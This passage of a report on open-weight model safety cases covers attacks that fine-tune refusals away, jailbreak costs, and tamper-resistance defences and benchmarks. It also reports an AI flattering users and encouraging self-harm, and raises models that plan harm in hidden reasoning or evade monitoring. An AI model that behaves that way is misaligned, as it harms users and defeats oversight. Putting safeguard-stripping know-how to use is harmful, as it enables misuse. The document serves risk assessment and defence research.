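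Releasing the weights weakens a safety argument much more if it relies on safeguards. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, four of the six safeguards (identity checks, classifiers, account bans and daily retraining) stop working because they depend on the developer's servers. Refusal training stays in the weights until someone removes it. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks still produce reports, but a fix reaches only the people who choose to download a new version.

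Clymer and colleagues also claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment, and that the developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. Neither claim holds once the weights are released. Their simulation of a sudden safeguard failure becomes more important, because determined users will remove the refusals. This makes the simulation close to the normal forecast, rather than the worst case it is for a hosted model. With the invented figures used earlier for a hosted assistant, the added deaths would rise from 6 a year to as many as 96.

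A developer that releases the weights has a few weak substitutes for the controls it gives up. It can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, which Tse and colleagues expect to prevent some accidents and deter unsophisticated users. It can also forbid certain uses in the licence, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that such terms are hard to enforce. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

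### Modification, visibility and recall

Most of these changes have one of three causes: anyone can modify the model, nobody can monitor all of its uses, and nobody can recall the copies.

Modifying released models is already common. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues note that standard tests often miss the damage that well-meant fine-tuning does to safety training.

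Without this visibility, the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. It also can't check its own predictions, such as an estimated refusal rate, because nobody can calculate the actual rate for a model running on thousands of private computers. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as misuse of similar hosted models and the altered versions that people upload to public sites. These would reveal some kinds of abuse, but not abuse by a group that never shared its copy.

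Two OpenAI models show how releasing weights makes a model harder to recall. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

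Removing the files from public sites would still be a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Motivated people could find a copy elsewhere or use one they had already saved. Flaws in the model also spread to products that other companies build on it, and each company has to install the fix itself.

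Developers can't take back weights they have published, so one that is unsure about the risk has a reason to wait, though waiting also delays the benefits. A safety case for a hosted model can rest partly on a promise to respond to problems, as long as the developer shows that it can keep that promise. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little to fix problems, so the safety case has to rest almost entirely on evidence available at release.

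### From one system to every derivative

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to argue that every derivative, or modified version, that others could produce is safe enough wherever they use it, whereas with an API it makes its argument for one system.

Nobody could support such a claim if it were taken literally, because with enough data and computation, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything. The safety case therefore has to specify how much modification it covers, for instance by setting limits on the money, computing power, data and skill available. A natural limit is the point at which altering these weights takes an attacker as many resources as getting the same capability some other way, because beyond that point the release gives the attacker no advantage.

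Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Zhang wants developers to write these assumptions down before testing a model, because developers often leave them implicit. For an open-weight model, this profile replaces the list of user groups in the specification. A developer might write that its tests cover a team of five machine-learning engineers with $500,000 and six months, but no state laboratory. A reviewer could then ask whether the testers had comparable resources.

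The safety case needs more than one user profile, because the person who modifies the model may not be the person who misuses it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced organisations comparable to a model developer. They point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run. The developer should therefore assume that a novice could have a model with modifications that only experts could make.

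Testing can't prove that every derivative of a model is safe. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. The problem is worse with derivatives, because one dangerous derivative is enough to refute the claim, while a hundred harmless ones show only that those particular modifications didn't make the model dangerous. Experiments can test how much effort it takes to remove a model's protections.

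### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much the two lost barriers can matter. Suppose that people make 200 serious attempts a year to cause a disaster with a hosted model. Safeguards stop all but 5% of them, and the developer fails to detect 20% of those that get through. Each attempt that passes both barriers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters per year is

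200 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.0001 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000 years. If the developer publishes the weights and both barriers disappear, the number becomes

200 × 0.0001 = 0.02

or one in 50 years. The risk is 100 times higher, a factor of 20 from losing the safeguards and a factor of 5 from losing detection. Even the hosted model is far over the limit in the sample case, which is 0.0000001 per year.

The calculation leaves out at least two things. The number of attempts might rise, because nobody can ban or report a person who runs the model privately. Modified models might also be more dangerous than the original. If the attempts doubled and each was three times as likely to succeed, the expected number of disasters would be 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years.

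The third omission, that some attackers would have used another tool anyway, works in the other direction. If 90% of them could have done equally well with an existing open-weight model, only 20 of the 200 attempts depend on this release, and it adds 0.002 a year instead of 0.02. The hosted figure needs a similar correction because people the API turns away may use another model. The factor of 100 therefore measures the effect of the barriers with everything else held constant, and the actual factor could be higher or lower.

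Releasing the weights also prolongs the risk, because a developer can shut down a hosted model after two years, but published weights remain available. If the chance of a disaster is a constant 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. The yearly risk would probably fall as defenders adapt, although attackers would also have more time to improve their modified versions.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

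In their 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues try to set release thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They assess a release along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and how people use the model, under what rules and oversight | Settings vary widely, and the developer can't enforce limits |
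| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including attackers, accidents and misalignment | All four groups of actors gain access at once |
| Enabling capability | The abilities that make a particular harm possible | The developer has to consider what a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders gain access too, but attackers may move faster |

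The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. Releasing the same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another, depending on society's defences at the time.

The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones because hosted models have barriers between their capabilities and the harm. In the invented calculation, the hosted model produced 0.0002 disasters a year when each attempt that passed both barriers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The open-weight model would be as safe with the same 200 attempts only if each had a 1 in a million chance of succeeding.

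Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should be. They recommend a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, which leaves a developer a lot of room to reach the answer it wants. A developer could also count the same danger twice. The thresholds apply to the model as released, and they are lower partly to allow for what others could do to it. If a developer has already tested the most dangerous version it could make, it shouldn't also lower the threshold to account for fine-tuning, although it should still allow for the lack of monitoring.

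Resilience is harder to apply to a release than the framework suggests. It refers to the society that receives the model, but people everywhere can download published weights, and an attacker can choose the least protected target. Evidence of strong defences in one country therefore shows little about the risk in others. If a disease can spread across borders, the weakest country's defences may matter most.

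Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in rules that allow them. To the company's credit, the framework is stricter on open weights than on hosted models. Z.AI also let vetted security partners evaluate its own GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. The rules would still be more credible if an outside body decided whether each release met them.

### The omission of loss of control

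The framework's list of risks includes misuse and accidents but not loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does, and that they will add it to the list if such evidence appears.

Their reason has some merit. The break-ins of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic involved closed models that the companies were running themselves. A company's newest model may have access to the company's code and infrastructure long before outsiders can use the model. Open weights also let more researchers study why models misbehave.

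Tse and colleagues cite no study that looked for an effect of openness and failed to find one, and openness could plausibly make matters worse. OpenAI can stop a model within 35 seconds because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. Someone who downloads a model has no such control unless they build it. Bengio and colleagues note that companies building on open-weight models inherit the models' flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring.

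The framework is also inconsistent on this point. It lists misalignment as a source of threat, and the red lines it adopts from a companion framework include loss of control. It also recommends that developers disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model might plan harm in that reasoning while its answers look compliant.

The developer has to show that the risk of loss of control is low enough, even if releasing the weights doesn't change that risk compared with proprietary release. The lack of evidence is a reason to treat the effect of openness as unknown, but the safety case still has to cover the risk. Waiting for evidence before addressing the risk is a poor plan because nobody can reverse the release.

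### What openness offers

Only the benefits of open weights that reduce risk belong in the safety argument. Other benefits are good reasons to publish a model but don't make it safer. The decision-maker can weigh these against whatever risk remains.

Outside scrutiny has some safety benefit. Researchers can check a developer's claims without asking permission, and red teams can use the same public tools as an attacker. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The main limitation is that if outsiders find a serious flaw after publication, the developer can correct its next model but can't repair the copies people already have.

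Releasing the weights also gives users more privacy and local control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a clinic can run one without a reliable internet connection. These benefits don't lower the chance of a catastrophe, but a decision-maker who considered only catastrophic risk would overlook much of the reason for releasing the weights.

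Using the released model for defence could reduce the risk directly. Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without depending on a provider that might refuse. In Clymer and colleagues' model, better defences reduce either the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. A developer can therefore include this benefit in its calculation if it has evidence of how large the effect is.

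Zhang doubts that defenders will gain more than attackers. Defenders have to guard against every way in because an attacker needs only one, and operators of critical systems may not trust unreliable AI tools enough to install them. An early poll of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

The overall size of the benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models. They infer from related work that the effect is probably positive, citing an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Software and model weights differ in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

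Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the added risk. But Bengio and colleagues say this only about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and they add that the answer depends on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. Their statement therefore gives little support to publishing the weights of a frontier model, the kind the framework covers.

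### Marginal risk

If similar models are already available, withholding one more may achieve little. This is the idea behind marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and other tools. The usual source is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues. According to Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and act as they improve.

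A safety case can use marginal risk as its objective. The developer then argues that releasing the model adds less than a certain amount of risk, rather than that the total risk is below a limit. Buhl and colleagues allow such comparative objectives and give the example of a self-driving car that must be at least as safe as a human driver. The analogy is imperfect because the car replaces a driver, whereas a new open-weight model is added to those already available.

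The result depends heavily on the baseline. Tse and colleagues would compare an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models. But because closed models usually refuse dangerous requests, the fair comparison is with what an attacker could obtain from them despite the safeguards, rather than with their full capability. An attacker may obtain almost all of that capability if a jailbreak costs $58, as FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5, and much less if nobody can find one.

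OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b illustrate the choice of comparison. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model at the time on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggests that releasing its weights could matter. But DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well, so the release seems to have added little on this particular test.

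#### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how much a new release can add. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. They used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks. Zhang gives Epoch's estimate as six months to a year. In 2024, Epoch had estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

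Individual results vary considerably from these figures. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 and matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on many reasoning benchmarks. A general index could therefore overstate or understate the gap for a specific dangerous skill. The February estimate also uses 2025 data, so a developer whose argument depends on the gap should measure it again for the relevant capability.

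The gap also gives defenders some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous capability today, defenders may have a year or less before a comparable open-weight model appears, which is enough time to patch some software but not to rebuild a country's biological defences.

#### Small steps that add up

Bengio and colleagues raise an important objection to judging releases by marginal risk. Each release can look acceptable on its own while the total risk grows substantially, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a rule allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, ten releases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times the original level, even if every developer followed the rule.

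A defender of using marginal risk can reply that blocking the tenth release wouldn't undo the first nine. This argument is strong when a model adds nothing that attackers lack, but the objection concerns models that each add a little. A defender can also reply that society adapts between releases, for example when companies that make DNA begin to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Defences might then improve fast enough to offset the risk that each release adds. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work against AI risks, so a safety case can't assume that defences will keep up.

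The most practical reply is to keep comparing each release with the models already available, but to limit the total increase across releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. A stricter version would compare every release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with those available now. The drawback is that once earlier releases had reached the limit, a later developer might have to withhold a model that added very little. But without a fixed reference point, nobody would be responsible for the total, because each developer would have to account only for its own small step.

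## How well do protections survive once anyone can modify the model?

A developer comparing a new open-weight model with existing ones can be badly misled by the released version's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI researchers then trained away the refusals and gave the model further training in biology. The modified model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, an example of a worst-case evaluation.

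### Why the released model gives only a lower bound

Let b be an attacker's budget, including money, skill, data and time. Let D(b) be the set of derivatives that someone with this budget could make. The worst case is then

W(b) = the highest danger score of any model in D(b)

The released model belongs to D(b), because an attacker can leave it unchanged, so its score is at most W(b) and may be far lower. W(b) never falls as the budget grows.

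A worst-case evaluation tries to get closer to W(b):

1. The developer chooses an attacker's skill and budget.
2. A team modifies the model as that attacker would, both to stop it refusing and to make it better at the dangerous task.
3. The team measures the result, including the model's ordinary abilities.
4. The developer compares the result with existing models, ideally after modifying those with the same effort.

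Ordinary abilities matter in the third step because a model that agrees to everything may no longer be much use to an attacker. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that when they made Qwen3-8B as compliant as possible without regard to its abilities, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

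Even a good evaluation gives only a lower bound, since no team can try every modification that its budget allows. The bound is tighter than the one from testing the released model, but how much tighter depends on how hard the team tried.

### The gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

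Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning software, which is probably better than what most attackers have. After the further training, the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

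For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and internal biology data. They compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
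| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Open-ended questions on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, and the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on most tests, so OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it was below that level too. This argument relies on the earlier judgement about o3 and on the tests being good substitutes for real tasks, most of which nobody could safely test. It also doesn't show how far below the threshold either model was. Only a month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High in biology.

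SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The comparison with open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, which might have caught up with the same training. The main evidence on the other side is the troubleshooting test, where even the unmodified gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the protocols weren't online. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

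The estimate of the model's absolute danger could easily be too low, because the team had little specialised data, used simple scaffolds, and did not add back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. The team also tested a near-final checkpoint, so a safety case for the released model would need to argue that the result also applies to it, though the final training steps probably changed little.

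#### Cybersecurity

Further training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions, and its score on a harder, professional set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so brief training in cybersecurity had little effect.

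Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk being noticed.

If weak general skills were holding the model back, a later model with better general skills could be far more dangerous without any special training. Closed models have taken over AISI's simulated company network. A developer of an open-weight model with similar general skills therefore couldn't rely on the gpt-oss result and would have to repeat the evaluation.

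### How the gap grows with size

The difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them is called the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They had no safe way to publish a test made of real weapons questions and answers, so they combined two measurements:

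effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of harmless but related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

Accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest models both reached 95% compliance, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those would have missed how much more dangerous the larger models could become.

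The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. The accuracy figures are also inflated. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test. The smallest model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge, in which case danger grows faster with size than the scores suggest.

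Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both with ordinary safety training. They did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards hard to remove.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to build resistance to tampering into the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be harmful, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

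*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, December 2024) challenged claims that safeguards can withstand fine-tuning. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the paper showed that small changes to an attacker's fine-tuning setup could remove such safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues add that TAR, a safeguard of this kind, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities, which is one reason they left it out of their experiments.

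Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and they may stop looking for other attacks once it holds. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other groups attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps.

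#### A common test for defences

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model in the same way. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

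All 21 models ended with a worst-case score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but it also lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test, measured before any attack, from about 0.45 to about 0.18. A developer would be unlikely to publish a model that had lost so much ability.

When Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, none withstood the full set of attacks. They then tried a much weaker attack that used little training and mostly harmless data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, every score was at least 0.82. A safety case that reported only the weaker attack would greatly overstate how well Booster protects the model.

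TamperBench covers only defences meant to keep a model refusing, and most of its models are small. In early tests on two larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so size doesn't seem to offer protection.

#### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacks are short because it has to run a new one for every adjustment to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates one long attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for many adjustments, training the model to minimise

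α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

θ stands for the current weights, and L measures how far the model's answers are from safe ones. The left-hand term penalises unsafe answers after the simulated attack, and the right-hand term penalises them before it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

A mathematical argument in the paper supports simulating longer attacks. When the simulated attack is shorter than the real one, training pushes the weights in a somewhat wrong direction, and the bound on this error grows with the difference in length. Reusing δ for a while adds a much smaller error.

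PATCHER's developers tested it mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on three harmful datasets. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on one benchmark after each attack.

| Harmful dataset used by the attacker | Ordinary fine-tuning | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

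The paper's headline claim, a 67.5% reduction on this benchmark compared with the next best method, comes from the top row. In the bottom row, the reduction is about 6%. An attacker can choose the data, so a safety case should use the row where the defence does worst. PATCHER still looks like progress over TAR, but its developers ran the comparison themselves on a small model, and earlier defences have done badly in second-party tests.

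Casper and colleagues expect that practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Tamper-resistant training can therefore help support a claim about how burdensome an attack would be, but not a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. At present, even the added burden looks small.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A model that never learned something dangerous has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep some harmless documents that the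 term list would have removed.

The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. When the test had no answer options, they scored about as well as chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still resisted this training, and by this measure filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training.

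Harmless fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Many people who adapt a model don't intend to make it dangerous, but they could remove this defence by accident.

#### How large the tested attack was

Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour, that comes to about $140, compared with the seven-figure budget of the attacker in the gpt-oss study. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the 550 billion in the models' original training. The sample case allows for further training of up to 10% of the original compute, roughly 180 times as much.

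O'Brien and colleagues concede that their test was small in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more for little extra money. They think the real obstacle is getting good data. The text they used in their attacks belongs to a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to build, including its test questions, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how data quality affects the result. If someone published a suitable dataset, other attackers would no longer face this obstacle.

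The models were also much weaker than other open-weight models of similar size, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts. The results are good evidence that filtering can work, but a frontier model developer would need to repeat the experiment at its own scale. AISI's October 2026 work on protein models found filtering effective but not necessarily durable, which is another reason not to assume the result carries over.

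### Why filtering seemed to fail for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It had not made that cut for o4-mini, another of its models, which performed about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models also performed similarly on biology.

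The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. If a fact appears 100 times in the training data, halving the data leaves about 50 copies, which may be enough for the model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant losing many harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues could also isolate the effect better, because they trained matched models that differed mainly in their data. Wallace and colleagues compared two existing models that may have differed in other ways, and these differences could have hidden a small benefit. Their comparison measured the effect of the halving, so it doesn't show what removing hazardous text achieved.

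The tests also measured different skills. A multiple-choice question about a virus may depend on a single fact, whereas troubleshooting an experiment also requires reasoning and general laboratory knowledge, which OpenAI had no reason to remove. A large reasoning model might work out some of the filtered information. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data, and whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

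These explanations are compatible, and the existing results can't distinguish between them. A direct test would train the same large model with and without the hazardous text and then attack both versions equally hard. This would be expensive, but a developer that wants to rely on filtering could start with smaller versions of its model and check whether the benefit shrinks as the models get larger.

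Wallace and colleagues conclude that if halving the biology data made no difference, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. However, they also say that restoring the removed hazardous text could make the model more dangerous. These claims are consistent because they concern different text, but the comparison with o4-mini involved only the halved biology data.

#### What filtering cannot remove

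Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any special knowledge. Evidence that a filter removed knowledge of virology therefore doesn't support a claim that the model will refuse harmful requests.

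A user can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with its summary. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about someone who can understand the document, but it is weaker for a novice who needs the model to explain a paper, connect it with others or work out why an experiment failed. A worst-case evaluation of a filtered model should therefore include fine-tuning, access to documents, and both together.

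### Wording the result in a safety case

It is tempting to summarise the gpt-oss study by writing that "fine-tuning cannot raise the model to High capability in biology". The study supports a narrower statement, which a safety case could word like this:

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint for biology. They simulated an expert team that had a seven-figure computing budget, specialised data and web browsing, but was unable to train such a model from scratch. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests. The researchers did not restore the text filtered from pre-training or try more complex scaffolds.

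This wording includes the checkpoint, the attacker, the budget, the tools, the comparison and the main omissions, so a reviewer can judge whether a real attacker might do better. The budget should list computing, data and staff time separately. In *Deep Ignorance*, the data could cost an attacker more than a hundred times as much as the computing, so a single total would hide what the protection depends on.

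A developer that wants to cover an attacker with a larger budget than it tested has to extrapolate from its results. It can support the extrapolation by repeating the evaluation at several budgets. If the danger score is still climbing at the largest budget, the developer can infer little about an attacker who can spend twice as much. If the score levels off well below the threshold, the developer has some reason to expect that more spending on the same method won't help the attacker, though a better method still could. Wallace and colleagues found such a plateau when they let the model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer.

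A budget in dollars also needs a date, because the same attack gets cheaper over time. If the cost halved every year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost $125,000 in three years. If the safety case also records the amount of computation and data, a later reader can work out the current price.

Even if tests suggest that removing a protection would cost an expert team $1 million, the developer can't assume that each novice would have to spend that much, because once anyone publishes a version of the model without the protection, everyone else can use it.

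## Which changes call for a new safety case?

Many changes can undermine a safety case after the developer has finished it. Attacks may start to take fewer resources, the developer may retrain the model or give it new tools, more people may get access, or an outsider may publish a better jailbreak. Someone then has to decide whether the existing argument still covers the system.

Approval given before a change is weak evidence that a system is safe after it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment that rechecked approved programs after their requirements changed. Of the 72 most recently approved programs, 20 were now unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways. Among the programs in use, 22 were unsafe. Rechecking programs before keeping them in use prevented all 22 failures and took about 23% more test runs. The numbers would differ for frontier models, but in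 this experiment the extra testing was small compared with the failures it prevented.

The simplest rule is to require a new safety case after every change. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a proposal for testing groups of AI agents, requires re-certification after any change to a deployment's resources, model, prompt or rules. Under such a rule, nobody can argue that a change was too small to count. But the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its assistant every day, so it would need a new safety case every day.

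A graded rule is more practical. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three responses to changes in a hosted system:

- **Full re-evaluation** if a capability score moves past a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of requests, or a new dangerous capability appears.
- **Updated documentation** if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift past a set threshold.
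- **Disclosure within a fixed time** if the developer changes a component such as the system prompt, a classifier, the tools or the computing budget.

They leave the thresholds open, and they concede that a developer could tune its model to the fixed tests while the model's behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. Disclosing a weakened classifier is also not enough when a safety case relies on safeguards, because the weakening can add as much risk as new weights.

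### A trigger for each kind of change

The table gives sample triggers for a hosted model whose safety case relies partly on safeguards. The numbers are invented, and a developer would have to derive its own from the argument in its safety case.

| What changes | Change | A new safety case is due when |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New checkpoint | Any dangerous-capability score exceeds the range the safety case covers, or refusals fall by more than the test's margin of error |
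| Model | Fine-tuning | Further training adds up to 10% of pre-training compute, or includes any material on a dangerous subject |
| Software | New tools | A tool gives the model a kind of access missing from the specification, such as making payments |
| Software | Longer autonomous runs | The model may work without human instructions for longer than the longest run tested |
| Software | Weaker filters | The combined miss rate on a fixed set of attacks exceeds the stated figure, or any route bypasses a filter |
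| Setting | More users | The estimated number of serious misuse attempts exceeds the figure in the risk calculation |
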